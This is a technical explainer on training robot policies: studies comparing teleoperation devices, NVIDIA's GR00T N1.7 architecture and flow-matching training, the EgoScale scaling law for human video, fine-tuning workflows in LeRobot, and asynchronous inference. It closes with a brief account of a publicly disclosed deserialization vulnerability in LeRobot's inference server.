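No study here tested Isaac Teleop, but several teams have compared the same kinds of device on other robots. Tao and colleagues gave 12 people five minutes to practise with each device, then timed them as they tidied pillows and poured beads from one wine glass into another. Shen and colleagues had three people with no experience operating robots collect demonstrations of four delicate tasks, such as moving potato chips without breaking them. *KUKAloha* (2026) covers a construction robot. *AhaRobot* (2025) compares a leader arm with a handle that a person moves freely, much like a VR controller.

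| Study and measure | VR controller or free handle | Leader arm | Handheld or worn gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, pillows: time | 39.0 s | 35.3 s | 8.4 s |
| Tao and colleagues, pouring: time | 29.1 s | 36.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Shen and colleagues: successes in 10 minutes | 3.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 to 17.8 |
| *KUKAloha*: success rate | 35% | 60% | not tested |
| *AhaRobot*: time | 45.2 s | 65.3 s | not tested |

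Neither VR nor leader arms are consistently better. *AhaRobot* used an early prototype leader arm whose wrist kept getting stuck when its joints lined up, so that result may not apply to good leader arms. Of Tao and colleagues' two timings, one favored VR and the other favored leader arms, and times varied widely between people. Their participants also used thumbsticks to drive the robot's mobile base, which an SO-101 doesn't have.

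In Shen and colleagues' test, operators moved the chips successfully in 2 of 94 attempts with VR, against 58 of 128 with the leader arm. VR had the higher success rate for washing a dish, at 65 of 78 attempts against 79 of 107, though the leader arm still produced more demonstrations. VR operators controlled the gripper's width by how far they pressed the trigger, as in LeRobot's example. The evidence is thin, with only three operators, but it suggests that VR is a poor choice for fragile objects and adequate for sturdier ones.

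The clutch also has a drawback, which Li and colleagues observed in a 12-person study of a VR interface with a clutch that works like LeRobot's. Participants found rotation unintuitive because they constantly had to let go and start again from a new reference. The study found no significant difference between VR and a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that sets the robot's speed and direction. By contrast, *Static Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a clear advantage for VR over the same kind of knob, with higher success rates and a lower workload, especially in tasks with fast or continuous motion.

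Handheld and worn grippers are much faster than either form of teleoperation. The person picks up the object with a copy of the robot's gripper while a camera and a tracker record the movement, so no robot needs to be present. All 12 participants in Tao and colleagues' study preferred this method. LeRobot's Isaac Teleop example doesn't offer it, although the worn grippers in that study used ordinary Quest controllers for tracking.

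Apart from any difference in speed, a policy may learn less from each handheld demonstration than from each teleoperated one. Shen and colleagues tested this with their own device, which works as both a handheld gripper and a remote control. They fine-tuned the same VLA, π0.5, on each kind of data. With 25 demonstrations per task, the success rate was 70.5 per cent for teleoperated data and 42.0 per cent for handheld data. Handheld data reached 59.1 per cent with 50 demonstrations and 78.4 per cent with 100. The team suggests that teleoperated data did better at 25 demonstrations because it shows the actual robot, with its own cameras and movements.

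At the team's average collection speeds, 25 teleoperated demonstrations take about 30 minutes and 50 handheld ones about 28. For roughly equal collection time, teleoperation produced the better policy, with 62 successes to 52 in 88 trials each. The lead is modest, and the times exclude resetting the objects between attempts. Handheld collection also lets several people work at once without a robot each, and its data can transfer between robots. A policy trained on 25 handheld demonstrations of opening a pouch succeeded in 68.2 per cent of trials on a different make of arm with the same gripper and camera.

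Combining sources of demonstrations may work better than using just one. When Tao and colleagues added teleoperated demonstrations to those from worn grippers, progress on a toy-tidying task rose from 75 to 95 per cent, while progress on the pillow task barely changed. But for toy-tidying, this added 288 demonstrations to the original 103, so the improvement may have come as much from the extra data as from the mixture. Li and colleagues kept the total at 100 demonstrations for a task that involved turning over a glass. Training on a mixture of kinesthetic and VR demonstrations led to success in 75 per cent of trials, against 70 per cent for kinesthetic demonstrations alone, a difference of one trial in 20.

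## How does GR00T N1.7 turn images and instructions into movement?

GR00T N1.7 produces each action chunk with two networks in sequence. A vision-language model (VLM) processes the camera images and the written instruction, then a diffusion transformer uses the VLM's output and the robot's current joint positions to generate movements. NVIDIA trained the model on robot demonstrations and more than 20,000 hours of egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing a task.

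NVIDIA calls the VLM "System 2" and the diffusion transformer "System 1". The names come from *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on the model's first version, and refer to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. The analogy is loose, since both networks run for every new chunk.

### Images and text

Suppose an SO-101 with two cameras gets the instruction "Grab the black cube". The VLM is Cosmos-Reason2-2B, an NVIDIA model with about 2 billion parameters. Its vision part cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. Its text part turns the words into vectors too, then processes the image and word vectors together in a series of layers. Each layer passes information between the vectors, so the vectors for one corner of the image can come to reflect that this corner shows the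 cube mentioned in the instruction.

An ordinary VLM uses its last layers to choose the next word of an answer, which a robot arm doesn't need. According to Jetson AI Lab's deployment tutorial, *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, the software removes the top 12 of the 28 layers in the VLM's text part and passes on the vectors from the remaining 16. The N1 team had found that using vectors from a middle layer instead of the last one made the model faster and its policies more successful.

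In its April release post, NVIDIA (2026) describes the model as a "reasoning" VLA whose VLM breaks a task into steps. The VLM's top layers have been removed, so it doesn't write a plan that a user could read or correct, and any breakdown into steps exists only in the vectors.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), the model card for a fine-tuned version, names Cosmos-Reason2-2B but also says that two other networks, SigLip2 and T5, encode the images and text. The same wording appears on NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* card, so it is probably left over from that card.

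### The diffusion transformer

Four more layers process the VLM's vectors before they reach the 32-layer diffusion transformer. According to *groot_dex_warehouse_ae*, user Kasra99's card for a fine-tuned version, the diffusion transformer has 1.09 billion of the model's 3.14 billion parameters.

The diffusion transformer works on a draft of the action chunk, which starts as pure random noise. It also receives the amount of noise left in the draft and the robot's state (joint positions and similar readings), which a small network encodes as a vector. In the N1 design, which later versions follow, self-attention layers alternate with cross-attention layers. In the self-attention layers, the actions in the draft exchange information with one another and with the state, which helps the movements fit together. In the cross-attention layers, they take in information from the VLM's vectors, such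 as where the cube is.

The output is a correction to the draft. The model applies it and runs the diffusion transformer again on the improved draft, for a total of four passes. A small decoder network converts the transformer's output into numbers for the particular robot.

Jetson AI Lab timed the model on a Jetson AGX Thor. The VLM, which runs once per chunk, took about 48 milliseconds, and the four passes took about 68. Data preparation brought the total to about 126 milliseconds. Lower numerical precision and a reorganised calculation cut this to about 40 milliseconds. Part of the saving comes from doing some of the cross-attention arithmetic once and reusing it, since the VLM's vectors stay the same during the four passes.

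### Flow matching

Flow matching is the method that trains the diffusion transformer to make these corrections. Training begins with a recorded chunk *A*, say 16 consecutive commands from a demonstration. The software draws random noise ε of the same size and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the chunk:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded chunk. In between, it moves along a straight line from ε to *A* with the constant velocity *A* − ε. The network *V*_θ receives the mixture, the VLM's vectors φ and the robot's state *q*, and training adjusts its weights θ to predict that velocity. The loss is the average squared error:

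$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert V_\theta(\phi, A^{\tau}, q) - (A - \varepsilon) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

NVIDIA samples low values of τ more often than high ones, so the network trains mostly on very noisy drafts. The N1 paper gives the target with the opposite sign, ε − *A*, but under the paper's own sampling rule that would move drafts away from the recorded actions. The code in *Isaac GR00T N1.5 模型架构*, an unofficial guide to N1.5, uses *A* − ε.

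When the robot is running there is no recorded chunk. The model draws noise as *A*⁰ and follows the predicted velocity in *K* equal steps:

$$A^{\tau + 1/K} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{K}\,V_\theta(\phi, A^{\tau}, q)$$

The N1 team found that *K* = 4 worked well for every robot they tried, and N1.7 uses four steps by default.

In a simple example, the action is a single number. If every demonstrator chose 1 in this situation and the noise happens to be −1, the velocity is 1 − (−1) = 2. Each step adds a quarter of that, or 0.5, so the draft goes from −1 to −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

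The method is more useful when demonstrators disagree, as when half of them passed the box on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). The last column below shows the path, assuming a perfectly trained network and bell-curve noise.

| τ | Everyone chose 1 | Half chose −1, half chose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

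At τ = 0 the draft contains no information about the side, so the network's best prediction is the average action, 0, minus the noise, −1, which gives a velocity of 1. The draft starts moving towards the middle. But a draft of −0.75 at τ = 0.25 is more likely to have come from a left-hand demonstration than from a right-hand one, so the predicted velocity begins to shift to the left. By the last step the left side is almost certain, and the draft ends at −1. In the same way, a draft that starts at +1 would end at +1. The random noise therefore determines which way the robot goes, and it misses the box in both cases.

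Using only four steps is less accurate when the noise lands near the middle. A start at −0.1 ends at about −0.80, a little short of a proper detour. More steps would bring it closer to −1, but each would require another pass through the diffusion transformer.

### Relative actions

An absolute action is a target position for the gripper in the robot's coordinates, such as (0.30, 0, 0.11) m. A relative action is a movement from the gripper's current position, such as 5 cm forward and 2 cm down. NVIDIA switched from absolute to relative actions in N1.6, the previous version, for most of the robots in the training data. N1.7 uses relative end-effector actions, which describe the movement of the gripper or wrist rather than of each joint. Robot and human movements share this format.

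Write *W*⁰ for the pose of the wrist at the start of a chunk and *W*ᵗ for its pose *t* steps later, both as matrices that combine position and orientation. The relative action is

$$\Delta W^{t} = (W^{0})^{-1}\,W^{t}$$

This measures movement relative to the wrist's starting pose, along the wrist's own axes. A person who moves a hand 5 cm forward produces the same numbers as a robot that moves its gripper 5 cm forward, even though their arms have different lengths and joints. Isaac Teleop's clutch relies on a similar idea. NVIDIA calls the shared format a key factor in the model's performance across different robots, in instructions for the model that the Hugging Face user yb reposted.

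NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) reports that relative actions produce smoother and more accurate movements than absolute actions, but that errors build up when the dataset is small and the robot then corrects itself less well. If a policy commands an absolute position and the gripper ends up 1 cm off, the next command still points to the right place. A relative command starts from the wrong place, so the 1 cm error carries over unless the policy recognises it from the images and the robot's state.

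Users don't have to keep the shared format when they fine-tune. In NVIDIA's *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)*, a tutorial for the Unitree G1 humanoid, the policy predicts targets for 43 joints and never receives the end-effector poses used in teleoperation. In *GR00T-N1.7 finetuned on super_chatton*, nvkartik trained the model on an SO-101 with chunks of 16 relative actions, but kept the gripper's opening absolute. People who fine-tune on joint angles still start from the pretrained model, but lose the direct match between the robot's actions and human wrist movements.

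### Several robots in one model

The length of the state differs between robots, so GR00T N1.7 pads every state to the same length. A small network specific to the embodiment then converts the padded state to a standard internal form. An integer called the embodiment ID selects this network. Each embodiment also has its own small networks for encoding draft actions and decoding the results. All embodiments share the VLM and the diffusion transformer, which hold most of the parameters.

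A robot that was not in the training data uses a spare slot called `new_embodiment`, as in NVIDIA's example for the SO-100. The user has to train the small networks in that slot on their own demonstrations, so someone with an SO arm can't just download the base model and give it instructions.

On a walking robot, GR00T N1.7 also depends on a separate controller to keep the robot balanced. In the G1 apple-moving tutorial, that controller runs alongside the policy. NVIDIA also offers a more closely integrated setup, in which GR00T N1.7 predicts compact codes and a second trained network, SONIC, turns them into commands for the legs, arms and hands.

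### EgoScale

The main new part of N1.7's training came from *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026), a study whose authors mostly work at NVIDIA. *EgoScale* tested whether video of people could teach a robot with fingered hands, and whether more video would help by a predictable amount.

The dataset contains 20,854 hours of first-person video showing 6,015 tasks in 9,869 places. Retail and consumer goods made up a fifth of it, and common tasks included folding clothes, cleaning shoes and potting plants. Most of the footage came from ordinary head-mounted cameras. The other 829 hours came from EgoDex, a dataset recorded with Apple Vision Pro headsets, which track hands more accurately.

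Video doesn't contain the commands that behaviour cloning needs, so the team calculated them for each frame:

1. Software estimated how the camera moved through the room.
2. A second program estimated the position and orientation of 21 points on each hand, relative to the camera.
3. Combining the two gave the wrist's pose in the room. Without this, a person who turned their head would seem to have moved their hand.
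4. The team converted the wrist poses to relative actions with the formula above.
5. An optimiser searched for joint angles that would put the Sharpa Wave, a robot hand with 22 joints, in the same pose as the human hand. It stayed within the robot's joint limits and started from the previous frame's solution, and a filter then smoothed the result.

The last step is similar to Isaac Teleop's retargeting for fingered hands, but it works on recorded video with no robot present. Since these recordings have no robot joint readings, the model received a learned placeholder for the robot's state.

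When the team left out the finger labels and trained on wrist movement alone, robots performed poorly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. Labels for fingertip positions gave mixed results, because small position errors could produce implausible joint angles. Labels for the 22 joint angles worked most consistently.

#### The scaling law

To measure the effect of more video, the team trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. They then tested how well each predicted hand and wrist movements in 2,000 recordings that they had kept out of training. Models with 1,000 or 2,000 hours improved at first and then stalled or got worse, a sign that they were fitting the peculiarities of a small dataset. For the best error *L* that each model reached, the team fitted a line against the logarithm of the amount of data *D*:

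$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

The line fits the five points almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.9983, where 1 would be exact. *D* probably counts thousands of hours, although Zheng and colleagues define it as the number of hours. With *D* in hours, the formula would give about −0.006 at 20,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. With *D* in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000.

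Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The team describes this as "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true for each doubling, but each additional hour helps less as the dataset grows. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowers the error as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much additional video.

#### Results on real robots

The team then fine-tuned each of the five models on a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid with two Sharpa hands. The robot had to roll up a shirt, separate and sort a playing card, move fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and transfer liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 teleoperated demonstrations, except the shirt task, which had 20. Average task completion rose with each increase in video, from 0.30 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000.

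Those figures include partial credit. With the syringe, for example, a robot earned 0.1 for picking it up and 0.2 more for drawing liquid, so 0.71 doesn't mean 71 per cent of attempts succeeded. The team trained each policy twice and usually ran ten trials per task with each trained version.

The team improved the results by adding a training stage between the video and the final task. This stage used 344 tabletop tasks that both people and the robot had performed, with matching cameras and the same motion trackers. It included about 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot data. With this stage, the average success rate was 54 per cent above that of a model with no pretraining. The video mattered more than the matched data, since a model trained only on the video beat one trained only on the matched recordings in most tasks.

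With both stages, the robot could learn a new task "one-shot", from a single robot demonstration plus 100 human demonstrations per object recorded with the same gloves and trackers. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles, while models that lacked either stage failed. Shirt folding wasn't entirely new to the robot, because the matched recordings included folding a towel, as NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) project page shows. The method greatly reduces teleoperation time, but someone still has to perform the task many times.

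The team also tested a Unitree G1 with its simpler, three-fingered hands. After they added some G1 recordings to the middle stage, pretraining on human video raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points in both tasks (putting a pen in a bin and placing dishes in a rack).

### How far the scaling law extends

NVIDIA calls EgoScale the "first-ever" scaling law for robot dexterity and says that more human data "directly and predictably" improves dexterity. The evidence is good for the R1 Pro between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human data, but much weaker outside those conditions.

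The law comes from a model, similar to GR00T N1, that the team pretrained on human video alone. NVIDIA trained N1.7 on a mixture of human and robot data and has published no comparison of N1.7 models trained on different amounts of video. The law also describes errors in predicting people's movements. Task completion rose as those errors fell, but the evidence for this link comes from five models and one robot.

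The G1 results show that human video can help a robot with simpler hands, but the team didn't repeat the comparison of data sizes on that robot. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists as open questions how much of the gain depends on the human-like 22-joint target hand and whether the method works equally well for hands very unlike human ones. The SO-101's two-jawed gripper is very different from a human hand, and EgoScale provides no evidence about what human video adds for a robot with that gripper.

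Zheng and colleagues say they do not extrapolate to datasets larger than those they measured. If the line continued, it would reach zero error at roughly 3 million hours. It must bend before then, because people do the same task in different ways and even an ideal model would make some errors.

Other groups have found similar trends. *HumanScale* (2026) fitted the same kind of line to models pretrained on 100 to 5,000 hours. It measured errors in predicting a robot's actions after fine-tuning, which is closer to what a user cares about. The fit was looser, with an *R*² of 0.86 for familiar tasks and 0.94 for new ones. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), another model, Dyna-2, kept improving both at predicting robot actions and at real tasks with up to a million hours of human video, almost 50 times as much as EgoScale used. These results make it likely that more video keeps helping, but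 they don't confirm EgoScale's coefficients, because the models and measures differ.

It is also unclear whether the hours themselves produce the gains. *Ego4WAM* (2026) argues that overall scaling curves don't show which properties of the video help a robot. Larger collections usually contain more places, objects and tasks, and *HumanScale* credits this variety for its results. *Open-HumanWAM* separated variety from hours in controlled comparisons and found that variety has its own effect, so a company that filmed 20,000 hours on one assembly line should not expect EgoScale's results.

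The studies differ most on whether human video needs matching robot data. *EgoVerse* (2026) found that 8 hours of varied human video alone did little for a robot, and that adding more helped only when the training data also included people doing the task in the robot's own setting. Two hours of such recordings were enough to make a difference. In EgoScale, by contrast, video alone produced large gains before the matched stage, probably because it used thousands of hours of video rather than eight. The *EgoVerse* result is more relevant to someone with a small collection of video.

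### What went into N1.7

NVIDIA has given two sets of figures for N1.7's training data. In April, it reported 20,854 hours of human video. In July, it reported about 32,000 hours of "real demonstration and human ego-centric data" and about 8,000 hours from simulation.

The figures are compatible, because the July total of 32,000 combines human video with recordings from real robots. If the human video is still the 20,854 hours of EgoScale, about 11,000 hours of robot recordings remain:

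| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human video (April figure) | about 21,000 | 52% |
| Real robots (by subtraction) | about 11,000 | 28% |
| Simulation (July figure) | about 8,000 | 20% |

NVIDIA hasn't published this breakdown, and it may have added human video between April and July. The shares also don't show how much each source influenced the model, since developers often sample some datasets more heavily than others. The simulated data comes from BEHAVIOR and RoboCasa, which simulate household tasks, and from a simulated version of the Fourier GR-1 humanoid. On the model card for the April release, NVIDIA lists 13 datasets and a 120-hour training run on 256 of its GB200 chips.

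### From N1 to N1.7

NVIDIA also used human video to train the first GR00T, N1, but without hand labels. It released N1 in March 2025, with 2.2 billion parameters. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) lists 2,517 hours of egocentric video in N1's training data, about an eighth of N1.7's. The N1 team trained a separate network to compress the change between one frame and a later one into a short code, which they used in place of an action. The same code could describe a person and a robot each moving their right arm to the left, but it contained no joint angles or distances.

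The N1 team also had only 88 hours of humanoid data, which they recorded by teleoperation. They fine-tuned video-generation models on these recordings, then gave the models new instructions for the same starting scenes to produce 827 hours of artificial robot video. For simulation, they cut a small number of human demonstrations into segments, adapted the segments to new object positions and kept only the runs that succeeded. In 11 hours, this produced 780,000 trajectories, which NVIDIA equates to 6,500 hours of human demonstration.

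| Version | Date | VLM | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | March 2025 | Eagle-2 | First version |
| N1.5 | June 2025 | Eagle 2.5, tuned further | VLM frozen during training; new objective for predicting the future |
| N1.6 | December 2025 | A Cosmos model with 2 billion parameters | Diffusion transformer doubled from 16 to 32 layers; relative actions; several thousand more hours of teleoperation |
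| N1.7 | April 2026 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 20,854 hours of labelled human video; action format shared with people |

NVIDIA froze the VLM, leaving its weights unchanged while the rest of the model trained, to preserve its grasp of language. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) reports that this and a simpler connection between the VLM's vision and language parts greatly improved how well robots followed instructions. When asked to pick one of two fruits, a GR-1 robot chose the right one 93 per cent of the time with N1.5 and 47 per cent with N1, which was no better than guessing.

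N1.5 added a training objective called FLARE, which taught the model to match a summary of what the cameras would show a little later. With FLARE, the model could learn from human video that had no action labels, and NVIDIA used this method to teach a GR-1 to handle unfamiliar objects. But the pretraining data NVIDIA lists for N1.5 contains no human video, and the data added for N1.6 came from real and simulated robots. N1.7 brought human video back into pretraining, with a labelled movement for every frame.

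NVIDIA describes N1.7 as a drop-in replacement for N1.6 that works with existing configurations. LeRobot users can't directly load policies fine-tuned on N1.5 into N1.7, because the two versions have different VLMs and N1.7's diffusion transformer has twice as many layers.

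## How do demonstrations become a working robot policy?

A developer records demonstrations, converts them if necessary, post-trains a model on them and runs the trained model on a robot. Many developers then record corrections and train again. NVIDIA's published example does this with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that moves an apple to a plate. The example uses LeRobot's data format, but each step runs in NVIDIA's own software. Someone with an SO-101 arm can do every step in LeRobot.

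### The scene and the balance controller

The developer builds the scene in Isaac Lab-Arena by choosing a background, an apple, a plate, a robot and a teleoperation device from a catalogue. NVIDIA's *Unitree G1 Static Apple-to-Plate Task* specifies a G1 with 29 joints, plus seven in each hand, so the policy predicts 43 joint targets. The simulator calculates the physics 200 times a second and sends the robot a new command every fourth step, or 50 times a second.

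The G1 doesn't walk in this task, but it has to stay upright while its arms move. To keep it balanced, NVIDIA uses AGILE, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *AGILE* (2026) explains that this network can control the lower body, with its weights frozen, while someone collects upper-body demonstrations for a VLA.

The person recording a demonstration controls only the poses of the robot's hands. A solver called PinkIK calculates the arm joint targets, the AGILE controller handles the legs, and the software records the resulting joint targets as the actions to learn. The training data therefore depends on the controller as well as the person. NVIDIA warns against recording with HOMIE, an alternative to AGILE, because it produces consistently different leg targets. A policy trained on HOMIE recordings but run with AGILE would receive joint positions unlike those in its training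 data. A developer who changes controllers will probably need to record new demonstrations.

### Recording and converting 400 demonstrations

The developer records demonstrations while wearing a Meta Quest 3 or Pico 4 Ultra headset. NVIDIA's *Teleoperation Data Collection* guide calls a keyboard or SpaceMouse impractical because the developer has to control both hands. A developer without a headset can emulate one in a web browser, but only to check that the software works.

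NVIDIA saved 400 demonstrations over several sessions, keeping only successful attempts. It recommends smooth movements, stable grasps and approaches from different directions. An attempt takes about 600 steps, or 12 seconds, so 400 would take about 80 minutes, plus time for failed attempts and breaks.

Isaac Lab stores the recordings in an HDF5 file, which a script converts to a LeRobotDataset. The script saves the robot's measured joint positions as the state, the joint targets as the actions, and the head camera's images as MP4 video. The developer supplies the written instruction and sets the frame rate to 50 frames per second, matching the control rate. Entering 30 by mistake would stretch the timestamps of a 12-second demonstration to 20 seconds.

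NVIDIA suggests converting one short recording before collecting the rest. The conversion script expects head-camera images in every episode, so this test can reveal that the camera was off before someone records 400 demonstrations without it.

### Post-training

NVIDIA's short version of the tutorial trains GR00T N1.7 for 20,000 steps on one graphics processor, with a batch size of 12. Each step trains the model to predict the 40 actions that followed each of 12 moments in the demonstrations. The full guide uses eight processors with 12 moments each, for a batch size of 96, which NVIDIA recommends for the best quality.

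The number of steps is the same, but the amount of training is very different. The table compares both versions with the SO-101 model that nvkartik fine-tuned entirely in LeRobot. The example totals and the G1's frames and passes are calculated assuming 600 frames per demonstration.

| | G1, short version | G1, full guide | SO-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Frames | about 240,000 | about 240,000 | 73,842 |
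| Batch size | 12 | 96 | 64 |
| Training steps | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Examples seen | 240,000 | 1.92 million | 1.28 million |
| Passes through the data | about 1 | about 8 | 17.3 |
| Hardware | One processor | Eight L40S processors | One H100 |
| Time | Not given | 4–8 hours | 5 hours 49 minutes |

The short training run goes through the data only about once, so it is better for learning the workflow than for getting the best policy. On the SO-101, the training error fell from 1.06 to 0.016, which shows that the model fits its demonstrations closely. Training error does not measure how often the arm completes the task.

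#### Which parts of the model change

Both G1 versions update three parts of GR00T N1.7 and freeze the language model. NVIDIA recommends this combination for better results but gives little explanation. The likely reasons follow from what each part does:

- **Vision network (updated):** It has to interpret images from this robot's camera in this scene, which may look unlike its earlier training images.
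- **Projector (updated):** These are the small networks that translate the robot's states and actions. The G1 uses the spare `new_embodiment` slot, so they have to learn its 43 joints.
- **Diffusion transformer (updated):** It has to generate the movements for the new task.
- **Language model (frozen):** All 400 demonstrations have the same instruction, so they contain almost nothing new about language. Further training could damage what the model already knows, and would use more memory.

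The training script also randomly varies the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the images, so the policy is less likely to depend on one exact shade of red to find the apple.

A lighter method freezes the vision network too. The model card *GR00T N1.7*, for an SO-101 version trained on MolmoAct2's community data, describes adding small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the part of the model that generates actions. The adapters have 55.4 million parameters, or 1.73 per cent of the model.

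#### The length of an action chunk

The developer also has to choose the length of the action chunk before training, because it can't change afterward. The settings used to run the policy have to match that length. The default of 40 actions covers 0.8 seconds at 50 commands a second. With 20 actions, the robot would look at the scene more often, but it would have to call the model twice as often. When a policy performs badly, NVIDIA suggests checking first for too few demonstrations or poor ones, then for mismatched settings, then for recordings made with the wrong robot configuration.

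Two programs are used to test the policy. One serves the model, and the other runs the simulation and requests actions from the model. In NVIDIA's sample result, the policy succeeds in its only attempt, which NVIDIA calls a quick smoke test. NVIDIA's *End-to-End Physical AI With the Unitree G1* course continues the same task on a real robot.

### The shorter route for an SO-101

LeRobot contributes only the data format to the apple task. For an SO-101, it has its own command for each stage:

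| Stage | G1 apple task | SO-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Isaac Lab-Arena | `lerobot-calibrate` |
| Recording | Isaac Teleop with Isaac Lab-Arena | `lerobot-record` |
| Conversion | Script in Isaac Lab-Arena | Not needed |
| Post-training | NVIDIA's separate Isaac-GR00T repository | `lerobot-train` |
| Running the policy | Isaac-GR00T as server, Isaac Lab-Arena as client | `lerobot-rollout` |

In the example in Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet*, the user calibrates the leader and follower arms, usually just once, then records 30 demonstrations of "put the red brick in a bowl" with two cameras. The right arrow key saves an attempt and the left one discards it. `lerobot-train` then trains ACT, the small policy, for 20,000 steps, which may take a few hours. The user can select GR00T N1.7 as the policy instead, but it needs a much more powerful graphics processor. One extra option sends the training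 job to a rented machine.

The cameras used to run the policy have to match those used to record the demonstrations. The *Cheat sheet* warns about this, but its commands name the cameras "top" and "wrist" for recording and "up" and "side" for running the policy. Anyone who copies the commands needs to correct the second pair of names.

Developers can also mix the two routes. NVIDIA's *Quick Reference* for its SO-101 course uses LeRobot's commands for calibration and teleoperation, and a separate software container to run GR00T. Mixing can require another data conversion, which people who train in LeRobot avoid. LeRobot records in version 3 of its format, but Seeed Studio's *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor* explains that the Isaac-GR00T repository needs version 2.0 and includes a conversion script. AWS Labs' *NVIDIA Gr00t Fine-Tuning Pipeline* requires version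 2.1.

### Running the policy and coping with delay

By default, `lerobot-rollout` waits for the model whenever it needs a new action chunk. With π0 on an RTX 4090, a robot that takes 30 commands a second would stand still between chunks for about as long as six commands take.

Asynchronous inference removes this pause by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) divides the work between two programs. The robot client runs on the computer attached to the robot, where it keeps a queue of actions and sends them to the motors. The policy server runs the model, often on a more powerful computer elsewhere on the network. When the queue runs low, the client sends the server the latest images and joint positions, and the robot carries out the remaining actions while the client waits for new ones.

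Let *H* be the number of actions in a chunk, Δ*t* the time each takes, and ℓ the delay before a new chunk arrives. The client asks for a new chunk when a fraction *g* of the old one remains. The robot avoids a pause if the remaining actions last at least as long as the delay:

$$gH\,\Delta t \ge \ell$$

With 50 actions per chunk, 30 actions a second and *g* = 0.5, the client requests the next chunk when 25 actions remain. Those actions last 0.83 seconds, well over π0's 0.21-second delay.

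The robot is still acting on old information, however. If each new chunk replaces what remains of the old one, the oldest action the robot carries out comes from an observation made about

$$(1-g)H\,\Delta t + \ell$$

seconds earlier. In this example, that is 1.04 seconds. If the robot finished each chunk before asking for another, it would be 1.88 seconds. For a cup sliding at 10 cm a second, the robot could be aiming about 10 cm behind it in one case and 19 cm in the other.

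A higher threshold *g* gives the robot more recent information but requires more computing. Hugging Face found 0.7 a good compromise and suggests starting at 0.5. It also writes in one sentence of its post that a lower threshold gives more frequent updates, but this contradicts the post's analysis.

The server may also add delay by skipping an observation to save computing if the robot's joints have barely moved since the last one. The joint check doesn't consider the images, so the server could miss that somebody moved a cup while the arm was nearly still. The client can mark an observation so that the server has to process it.

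#### How much time it saves

Cadene and colleagues tested SmolVLA on an SO-100 with both methods. The client and server ran on the same computer, so any gain came from overlapping the work rather than from better hardware.

| Measure | Waiting for each chunk | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, three tasks | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| Success rate, sorting | 70% | 50% |
| Average time to complete a task | 13.75 s | 9.70 s |
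| Cubes moved in fixed-time tests | 9 | 19 |

Hugging Face describes this as a roughly twofold speed-up in completion time with a comparable success rate. However, the twofold gain is in the number of cubes moved, and completion was only about 1.4 times faster. The success rate was similar for two tasks but fell by 20 percentage points for sorting. The test was small, so that drop may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check accuracy as well as speed.

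#### Joining the chunks

A new chunk may also conflict with the one it replaces. If the old chunk steers left around a box and the new one steers right, the robot jerks when it switches between them. LeRobot can average the overlapping actions, but that could again send the robot into the box.

Real-time chunking solves this by making the new chunk continue the old movement. Suppose the model takes four time steps to produce a new chunk. The robot carries out the next four actions of the old chunk while it waits, so the method keeps the first four actions of the new chunk close to those. It gradually loosens this constraint over the next few actions and removes it for the later ones, so that they can be based on the new images. The method only adjusts the flow-matching steps that generate the chunk, so the model needs no retraining.

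Hugging Face's *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)* guide recommends keeping about 8 to 12 steps consistent. More steps give smoother movement but slower reactions. The guide lists π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA as suitable models, but not GR00T N1.7, which also uses flow matching.

### A security flaw in the inference server

In April 2026, a critical flaw in LeRobot's asynchronous inference software became public. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the policy server and robot client accepted data over unencrypted connections without checking who had sent it. They unpacked the data with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data it unpacks. An attacker who could reach either program over the network could therefore run code on the computer hosting it. On the client, that code could include commands to the robot.

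VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw before a fix was available, and VulnCheck expected a fix in version 0.6.0. That version probably contains the fix, since PT Security's *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists only earlier versions as vulnerable, but Hugging Face's announcement of 0.6.0 doesn't mention a security fix.

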